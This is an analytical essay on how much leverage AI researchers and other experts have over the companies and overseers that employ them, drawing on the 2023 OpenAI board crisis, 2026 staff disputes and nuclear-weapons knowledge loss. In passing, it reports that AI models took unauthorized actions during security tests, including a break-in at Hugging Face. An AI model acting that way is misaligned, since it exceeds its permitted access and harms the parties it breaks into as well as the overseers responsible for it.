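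The board's other option was to let the company fail. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner replied that it would be consistent, and said he thought she had put it even more directly. The staff letter had made the same allegation. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that these were not such circumstances.

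Toner's position is easier to defend than it sounds. The nonprofit existed to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and the company was only a means to that end. Directors who believed they could not trust what the chief executive told them might reasonably have preferred no company to one they could not supervise. Microsoft could have vetoed a formal dissolution, but the directors could have let the company collapse without one by continuing to refuse to reinstate him while the staff left.

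But the Microsoft offer meant that the research would continue even if OpenAI collapsed. The same people would have built the same kind of systems for a business with a duty to its shareholders, and the nonprofit would have had nothing left to oversee. The board could still shut OpenAI down, but it could not run it on different terms. A director who cared only about the mission could have accepted mass resignations before the offer, but after it had a reason to give in, because a compromise would at least keep the researchers under a nonprofit board.

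Events fit this account fairly well. On Sunday night Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the directors the staff letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Early on Monday, after Nadella's announcement and Sutskever's change of mind, she told Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign. Three of the four remaining directors still supported the dismissal, so they kept their majority. But they had lost Sutskever, the only one of the four who worked in the laboratory, and he had written the case against Altman.

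### Which explanation is enough?

Some observers point to money, which explains the employees' behavior better than the board's. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. This gave employees a good reason to sign the letter, since the sale could go ahead if Altman returned, and Microsoft had planned to match what they stood to lose if he didn't. The directors had no duty to protect anyone's shares, and they would have cared about the sale only because it made people more likely to leave. Money also can't explain every signature, since Sutskever, who had a large stake, testified that he had not been worried about losing it.

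Microsoft's control of the computers would not have been enough to reverse the board's decision either. OpenAI could not have trained large models for long without them, but there is no sign that Microsoft threatened to cut it off, and Microsoft's products relied on OpenAI's models. If the staff had been willing to work under Shear, Microsoft would have had good reason to keep supplying him. The computers mattered mainly because they made Microsoft a place where the staff could continue their work.

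Altman also campaigned for his return. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of him and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, many of them about how to get him reinstated. This casts doubt on the idea that the letter was purely spontaneous, but it doesn't show that he created the revolt, because people were resigning and offering their support within hours of the announcement. However hard a dismissed leader campaigns, he can still lose if his staff are content to stay, as Salomon's traders were when their chairman resigned in 1991.

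The directors made Altman's campaign much easier. They had been poorly informed for years, and Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. They relied heavily on two executives, Murati and Sutskever, for their case against Altman. Sutskever took most of his evidence from Murati and did not check it with the other people involved. The directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side or consult Microsoft before they acted. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

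The board said very little after the announcement. Its statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" but gave no examples, and Nadella testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors even in private. He called the affair "amateur city". Murati later said that the board had not followed a process people could trust (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Toner complained that Murati had refused to tell her team how much her own criticisms had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that she herself would determine the outcome.

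Secrecy had helped the directors reach a decision before Altman could stop them, but it left no one prepared to defend that decision. They also depended on the same two people for their evidence and for keeping the company running, and both changed sides. The directors might have won if they had secured Murati's public support before they voted, or given the staff enough detail to make some of them hesitate. But companies don't normally reverse a dismissal just because it was clumsy. If OpenAI could have replaced its researchers within a few weeks, the board could have put up with the anger and kept Shear.

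None of these causes alone would therefore have been enough to bring Altman back. The difficulty of replacing the staff comes closest, because it could have left the board unable to run the company. But the directors might still have accepted that and let the company close. For them to reinstate Altman, the staff also needed somewhere else to continue the work. Irreplaceable staff and a credible job offer to all of them would probably have been enough together, even against a more experienced board. The other causes mostly made employees more willing to sign the letter threatening to leave.

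### What happened to oversight afterward

D'Angelo kept his seat, although the signers' letter had called for every director to resign. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and he accepted an investigation into the events behind his dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale, the law firm that carried out the investigation, had concluded that the old board acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

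Microsoft had a say in choosing the new directors, though it had no right to one. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their links to competitors, and neither joined the board. Microsoft also suggested 13 or 14 people. OpenAI chose none of them at first, but one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the following March. When a lawyer asked Nadella what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its advice, he answered, "None." Microsoft was therefore better able to keep people off the board than to put them on it, and even that depended on Altman and the directors wanting Microsoft's goodwill.

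In October 2025 OpenAI's company became a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and its nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The change needed Microsoft's consent because Microsoft already held a veto. Afterward the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Taylor testified that the foundation's board still controls the company, so on paper it can still overrule management. But seven of the board's eight members, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee.

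The board had few staff of its own. Nadella acknowledged in May 2026 that he did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March of that year. If a future board distrusted the chief executive, it would again have to rely on his staff for facts, unless it hired outsiders. OpenAI now also buys computing power from Amazon and others, so it depends less on Microsoft's computers. This gives the company more freedom, but it doesn't give the foundation anyone who could take over the research.

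The court dismissed Musk's claims without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had helped them do so. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict. Musk said he would appeal.

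## How much leverage do AI researchers have over their companies now?

Since 2023, when OpenAI's staff made the company's board back down, the most sought-after AI researchers have become better paid and freer to change employers. In 2026 they and their colleagues pressed executives over political donations, state laws and safety. Only one of the changes that followed came after a documented warning that employees might leave. OpenAI also dismissed three members of its safety staff that year.

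### What does a top researcher cost?

The scarcest people are those who have led the training of a large model. A recruiter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese market, says that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage. Recruiters profit from an impression of scarcity, but a personnel officer at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, recalled that its 2024 list of recruiting targets had only a few hundred names. The computing for one full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million (about $14 million), so someone who remembers which approaches failed can save her employer more than it spends on her.

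Reports of how much AI researchers earn are uncertain. In July 2025, according to press reports, Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million to staff a new laboratory. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) compares what each side said. Sam Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and cheap relative to the value at stake. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Altman and Mann were describing a competitor for their own staff, and Meta had a reason to discourage new recruits from asking for $100 million.

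Larger figures refer to total pay over several years. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, repeats foreign reports of up to $300 million over four years but warns that some of the reported numbers are inflated. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, also says the most elite researchers get packages worth hundreds of millions. A few people probably did get offers of that size, though the $100 million bonus remains doubtful. Most researchers earn far less. 钟 says senior researchers at Google DeepMind earn $500,000 to $2 million a year.

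The companies can afford the highest pay packages for AI researchers. A package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year, about 0.01% of the $700 billion or more that the four largest cloud companies reportedly planned to spend on data centers and chips in 2026.

The timing of pay also affects researchers' leverage. Companies usually hand over promised stock gradually, and employees who leave early lose whatever has not yet *vested*, or become theirs to keep, which gives them a reason to stay. Fortune (2026) reports that Google and Meta have offered AI researchers packages that vest faster, sometimes letting them turn stock into cash within months. This helps attract recruits, but it also reduces what they lose by leaving. A researcher due $40 million in stock would give up $30 million by leaving after one year if it vested evenly over four years, but nothing if it all vested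 in the first year.

AI researchers sometimes change companies quickly, and sometimes in groups. In June 2026 Google lost two famous researchers within three days. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI. In July Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the startup Mira Murati leads, saying she was worn out. Two days later, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), reports said she was running OpenAI's research on AI that improves itself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hired three people from the same startup at once in January, and that an OpenAI executive said this had been in the works for several weeks.

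Even so, large companies survive heavy turnover. According to counts from People in AI, which 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Most of those who left can't have been key people. The same source puts the median researcher's time at Anthropic at 0.8 years, which could reflect growth rather than restlessness. The number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150%, and if that happened within a year, at least 60% of them had joined during that year.

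High pay does not by itself give researchers influence over policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned his staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission, 新智元 reports. A company can keep such people by paying them more, but a researcher who has ten offers and objects to what the company is doing is harder to keep, because a raise doesn't address her objection.

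### The donation that Greg Brockman did not make

The clearest case of 2026 concerns the private money of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise unlimited sums) that backs congressional candidates who favor the AI industry. The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that in February the group told the New York Times to expect the money by the end of March. The money did not arrive. In May Brockman said in an interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

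*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, draws on messages from OpenAI's internal Slack. On June 1 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post on OpenAI's political views, in which the company said that no outside political group spoke for it. A message in the Slack thread warning that researchers could leave for Anthropic drew 24 "agree" reactions. On June 11 Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

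He did not announce this publicly, and the second quarter also ended without a payment. In July some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that other employees, the top donors among Brockman's staff, had already given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate Brockman opposed, and to groups backing Bores. The Times first reported Brockman's change of plan on September 30.

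People disagree about how much the staff influenced Brockman's decision. The Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind, but it competes with Leading the Future and gains from looking effective. Brockman's own message is better evidence, because he mentioned the effect on people at the company when he said he would stop. But the payment was already two months late when Kwon previewed the blog post, and Brockman had voiced his own doubts in May. Neither fact rules out staff influence, since he may have withheld the money because of earlier complaints.

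The warning about Anthropic was a weak exit threat because, like Schlesinger's 1978 warning about weapons designers, it only predicted that people might leave. The 24 people who clicked "agree" did not commit to resigning, and they were far fewer than the 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition the following month. But the prediction was easy to believe. In February 2026, according to 钟, the data firm SignalFire had found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI.

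Dropping the donation was also a small concession. Suppose that losing one top researcher would cost OpenAI $100 million, and that the donation was worth its full $25 million to Brockman and the company. If one such researcher were thinking of leaving, dropping the donation would make sense only if it cut the chance of her leaving by more than 25 percentage points. If ten were thinking of leaving, a cut of just over 2.5 points each would be enough. So a mild warning could have worked here but could still fail to change a decision the company cared about more, such as when to release a model.

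Neither the staff nor the board had a formal right to tell Brockman how to spend his own money. The staff influenced an executive's private choice, and the super PAC could operate without his money because it had also received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### Did staff change company policy?

In 2026 OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside the company but said its positions ultimately follow from how fast its technology is advancing. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives had decided to shape regulation because political backlash and safety incidents had made some of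 it look inevitable.

These explanations are compatible, and none includes a threat to leave over either bill. But an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. Executives who believe this may change their policies before anyone threatens to leave, as the government does in Clark and colleagues' longer game. This influence is almost impossible to measure from outside, because an executive who fears losing people will support the same bill as one who has been persuaded by the evidence.

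The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By late July it had 1,134 signers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later passed 1,170. The signers wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They made no threats and no demands of their employers. The petition was hardly a revolt against management, since Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it.

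The statement may still have made later action easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. In Granovetter's terms, people who had been waiting for others could now see how many there were.

In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the concern behind the petition. The companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorized actions during security tests, including a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These incidents alone would have justified a pause, and executives who had signed the petition may not have needed persuading. The pause was also limited, as OpenAI began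 training a model on August 28 that was much more powerful than any it had released.

On September 7, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, as he had earlier at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". The post had 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). *One exit after another* (Tech Brew, 2026) reports that at least four senior people had already left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February, several of them with public warnings. Coxon's resignation was unusual because colleagues who stayed agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that the company did not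 yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees were more concerned the more senior they were.

Coxon used his resignation to reach the public, but he set no terms for staying, and once he had left he had nothing more to withhold. Hubinger and Marks spoke out and kept their jobs. If they and a few dozen others had said they would follow Coxon unless Anthropic changed a particular policy, the company would have had to choose between changing it and losing them. Instead, they embarrassed the company without forcing that choice.

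Worries about unreleased models had spread further by November. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and pointed to a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to improve security. Mills does not report any collective threat to resign.

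### Could researchers also constrain a government?

None of these disputes set researchers against a board, as the 2023 letter had. Researchers mostly influenced governments through their employers. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the company clashed with senior officials earlier in 2026. She suggests that any deal an AI company makes with the administration, with other companies or globally will also have to be acceptable to its top scientists. She mentions employees' letters at key moments, but no threat to leave over the Pentagon deal.

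Some officials complained to Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal one moment and support it the next. A source close to the administration argued that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and citing an accord it had just signed with the president. The complaint may partly reflect annoyance that OpenAI had moved toward regulation.

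It also describes a problem for a government that needs a company's cooperation. An executive can sign an agreement to build something, but the government won't get it if the necessary researchers refuse to work on it. The government can still restrict the company, and here too it can stop work more reliably than it can direct it. Many of the same researchers were asking Washington for more control over the pace of AI. They opposed some of the government's aims, but not oversight itself.

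### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which denied wrongdoing and gave an account of each case:

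- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter argues that he followed the rules as they stood, in an investigation for which the company was still writing policies.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for that access to end, the IT department failed to remove it, and she reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.
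- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew of the work.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three researchers worried that OpenAI might now back away from a promise to give outside auditors lasting access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports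 that OpenAI said it had not abandoned its safety commitment.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The letter acknowledges some of the events, such as the opened email, so part of the dispute is about whether what happened broke a clear rule. Either way, OpenAI decided it could do without the three while its safety record was under heavy public scrutiny. Wang urged employees to take a stand, but no group of colleagues is known to have threatened to leave on their behalf.

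The three wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, OpenAI's oversight bodies will hear less from the people they depend on for facts. METR has also lost the employee who handled its technical questions.

### Being an expert and being needed

OpenAI has disbanded several safety teams, usually after their leaders left. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team called Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team that month. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and he now works for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned as head of AGI Readiness, and that team ended too, according to The Next Web. OpenAI broke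 up two more safety teams in 2026, Mission Alignment in February and the group that assessed catastrophic risks in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

Few people in the field had better credentials than Sutskever and Leike, and Leike moved straight to a strong competitor. But their expertise and outside options did not give them enough leverage to make OpenAI meet their demands, because the company could release products without Superalignment's results, at least for a while. When they left, the team lost its strongest defenders and became easier to close.

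Capabilities researchers can be in the same position. TechBriefly (2026) reports that OpenAI denied or cut back researchers' funding requests for projects outside its language models, and wound down several of those projects. The teams behind its image and video generators were short of resources. Rivals might well have wanted these skilled researchers, but OpenAI's main business did not depend on their next result. 宁 argues that employers pay the highest premium to whoever holds the current bottleneck, and that the premium moves when the bottleneck does, even if the person's ability has not changed. Leverage over policy should move with the bottleneck too.

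The evidence for this is suggestive at best. OpenAI might also have fired someone essential to its next training run for mishandling information, and companies reorganize teams for many reasons. But the pattern fits Hickson's point about being central to others' work. It also creates a problem for oversight, because boards and regulators rely on safety researchers to tell them what a model might do, while executives racing to release it may see the same people as a source of delay. So the specialists overseers most need often have the least leverage over management.

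New rules could give AI researchers more leverage. If a law or contract required qualified staff to assess a model's safety before its release, the company could not sell the model without them, and they would gain some of the power that the weapons laboratory directors held. A voluntary company requirement would help less, because executives could weaken it when a staff refusal became expensive.

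## Can experts' knowledge be written down well enough to replace them?

An overseer that fears losing its experts can ask them to write down what they know. Good records make experts faster to replace, but mostly when the replacements already have much of the same skill. People working from the documents alone usually have to repeat much of the original work, and may not find out what is missing until something fails.

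### What bomb designers could not put in a textbook

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could lose the ability to do it. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories.

By the late 1980s, weapons designers used computer programs, which they called codes, that ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. The codes were approximations. One interviewee said they explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers thought a code's prediction was pretty good if the energy released in the test came within 25% of it. They relied on experience to judge which results to trust. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and failed,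 because the subject was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about 50 good designers in the country, and another about 70.

Manufacturing also required judgment. Parts picked up small nicks and scratches, and it would have cost too much to discard or fully test each one. The factories sent reports to the designers, who decided which scratches mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

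The designers had self-interested reasons to say that nobody could write their craft down. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and people whose knowledge fits in a manual are easier to replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered whether these interests explained the claim. They found that the few laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes. They also examined the experience of countries that built the bomb later, which American designers could not influence.

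### Copying the bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists decided to copy it but took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later recalled that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

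About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them later compiled a manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, and the explosive castings shrank unevenly, so the British team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design that had already worked in a test, but still needed several years to master it. An American official said that the design, like a cookbook, didn't guarantee success on the first try.

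| Program | Help with weapon design from earlier programs | Years from start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–45 | None | 3 |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Detailed diagram and description | 4 |
| Britain, 1947–52 | Experienced people and a manual written from memory | 5 |
| France, 1955–60 | None known | 5 |
| China, about 1955–64 | Shredded but legible Soviet notes | 9 |

*How long five countries took to build an atomic bomb, from dates collected by MacKenzie and Spinardi.*

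The dates don't show how long the design work alone would have taken, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. Some also had less money and industry than the United States. All of these first tests succeeded, which counts against the view that the skill can pass only from person to person. Livermore, by contrast, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first three tests failed, partly because it had deliberately tried something different.

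Later nuclear programs benefited most from knowing what would work. Soviet scientists knew that a plutonium bomb had exploded, so they could pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. They still had to learn for themselves how to cast the explosives and make them detonate at the same instant.

From this history, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in a qualified sense be "uninvented". If nobody designed or built one for perhaps two generations, the skills would die with the people who had them, and a country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them even if it had kept the drawings. It would have some advantages over the original inventors, because it would know that the task was possible, could borrow skills from the nuclear power industry and makers of conventional explosives, and might settle for a crude bomb. Uninvention would therefore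 make rearmament slower and easier to detect, but not impossible. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) likewise includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

### Three physicists and a library

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, a 1960s test in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Livermore chose them because they had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. They worked part-time for about three years and chose the harder of the two known designs, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. Livermore's experts judged that the design they submitted in 1967 was credible and would produce an explosion about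 as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

This is weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi than it seems, because the physicists had to produce only a design. When they needed an experiment, they described it on paper, and the laboratory's experts worked out what the result would have been. They never had to cast explosives, shape plutonium or find out why a measurement had gone wrong, the work that took up most of the time in the Soviet and British programs. They also depended on experienced designers to tell them whether their bomb would work. Without those designers, they could have checked the design only by building and exploding the bomb.

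Robert Oppenheimer had expected something similar in 1942, when he estimated that about six theorists could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. The experiment suggests that he was roughly right about the theory. But Los Alamos needed about 3,000 people by the end of the war, because so much of the work was engineering. An overseer can make the same mistake by assuming that a new engineer who explains a system correctly could also run it.

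### How the United States forgot how to make Fogbank

The American weapons program later lost some of its own knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a submarine warhead. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons program, was preparing to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of how to make the material, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. It had also dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant.

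Managers recognized the danger and planned to build a new facility early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute for Fogbank. But the new facility opened about a year late, because the schedule was unrealistic and the agency disagreed with its contractor about safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the money went to other warheads, and resumed only in 2004. The agency dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although its own review of an earlier warhead had warned against that assumption. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests.

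Staff rebuilt the manufacturing process from historical records, according to a Los Alamos article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. In March 2007 they found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas ready while it waited.

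The cause turned out to be a missing impurity. The original material had needed it to work, but nobody had known this. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, newer cleaning methods removed the substance that had produced the impurity. Once the scientists understood this, they could control Fogbank's quality better than the people who had first made it.

More thorough records might not have prevented the problem, because the original workers could not have written down what they did not know. Interviewing them might have helped, but only if someone had thought to ask how they cleaned the ingredients.

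People drew different lessons from the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a critic of the weapons program, argued that GAO had found bad management rather than a lack of expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another critic, argued in *Curating the Stockpile* that the agency had only needed to give the work more emphasis, and objected that others had used the episode to argue for new warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that the agency's spokesman also denied that it had lost crucial skills, though he called retaining and training scientists "an ongoing concern".

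The denial is hard to accept, because GAO found that the agency had lost the knowledge. But the critics are right about the delay. The plan allowed 30 months between opening the facility and finishing the first warhead, and the work took about that long. The planners had therefore estimated the relearning time quite well, and they fell behind because they started a year late.

### After the last nuclear test

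The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the laboratories began trying to preserve what their older staff knew, partly through records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings from the Rocky Flats plant, which made most of the plutonium cores still in American weapons. The boxes are stored in a Denver vault. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, its scientist Mark Chadwick led colleagues during the COVID-19 pandemic in documenting new research on the Manhattan Project's experiments in 46 papers in a classified journal. The laboratories also recorded interviews with retiring designers, and had veterans train newcomers with simulations and data from old tests.

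The experience of being proved wrong is harder to preserve. During an earlier pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left and the remaining designers came to trust their codes more. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated how aging affected the weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile. At a meeting in 1993, a Los Alamos veteran predicted that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". He warned that people who have lost the skill may also be unable to notice that they have lost it.

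Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, also doubted that simulation could replace testing as a way to train designers. Before a test, a designer had to commit to a prediction, and a wrong one could embarrass her in front of her colleagues. A simulation checks her work only against assumptions that earlier designers built into it. In a less gloomy 2012 account, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke described the laboratories as repairing the credibility of their knowledge by relying on computing and nonnuclear experiments instead of full tests.

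Both views are reasonable. Computers, codes and knowledge of how weapons age have all improved enormously since 1958. But later warheads have smaller margins for error than those of the 1950s, and the laboratory directors' annual assessments now depend partly on people who have never seen one of their designs explode. The laboratories could check some of new designers' judgment by asking them to predict the results of old tests they have not been shown. This would work best with tests that nobody had used to adjust the codes, and it would reveal little about problems that those tests did not involve.

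### Rules for documenting financial models

Banks have a more ordinary version of the problem, because they rely on mathematical models that only a few employees may understand. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance asking banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails, and to have people independent of the developers test it. The regulators also recognized that developers find documentation tedious, and told banks to give them incentives to do it well.

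On April 17, 2026, regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies responsible, said that banks would not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The agencies also withdrew related documents such as a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a handbook for examiners, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

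A bank's board can still insist on full documentation, but it can no longer tell reluctant developers that examiners will criticize the bank for lacking it. The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out. Those systems are among the hardest for an outsider to understand.

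Written descriptions are easier to test in finance than in weapons design. A reviewer can often rebuild a pricing model from its description and compare the two versions' results within weeks. If the results differ, either the description is incomplete or someone has made a mistake. But a model is only part of what a trader knows. A newcomer who read a perfect description of how AIG Financial Products valued its contracts would not have learned which banks might agree to take them over.

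### What an AI lab's logs leave out

An AI lab can record far more of its work than the makers of Fogbank could. Training happens on computers, so the lab can save the code, the settings, the data and copies of the model at each stage. A new team with all this and enough computing power could probably repeat an old training run. It would have more trouble with the lab's next run, which will be larger and may go wrong in new ways.

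When Meta released its language model OPT-175B in 2022, it also published its engineers' logbook. Over about two months, the engineers restarted the training by hand at least 35 times, mostly because of hardware failures. When the training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved copy and reduced the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. A reader can see what they did, but would still have to decide whether similar instability in a different model needs the same treatment or will pass by itself.

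Logs also tend to omit the ideas that researchers considered and rejected, although remembering past failures is part of what makes a top researcher valuable. Much of this knowledge isn't tacit, so a lab could record it by requiring a short note on every abandoned experiment, including why the team gave up. The notes would cost little compared with the computing.

Rivals often catch up quickly without seeing a lab's records. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it was trained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek released the finished model and a paper on its methods but not the training data or code, so the AI company Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct them.

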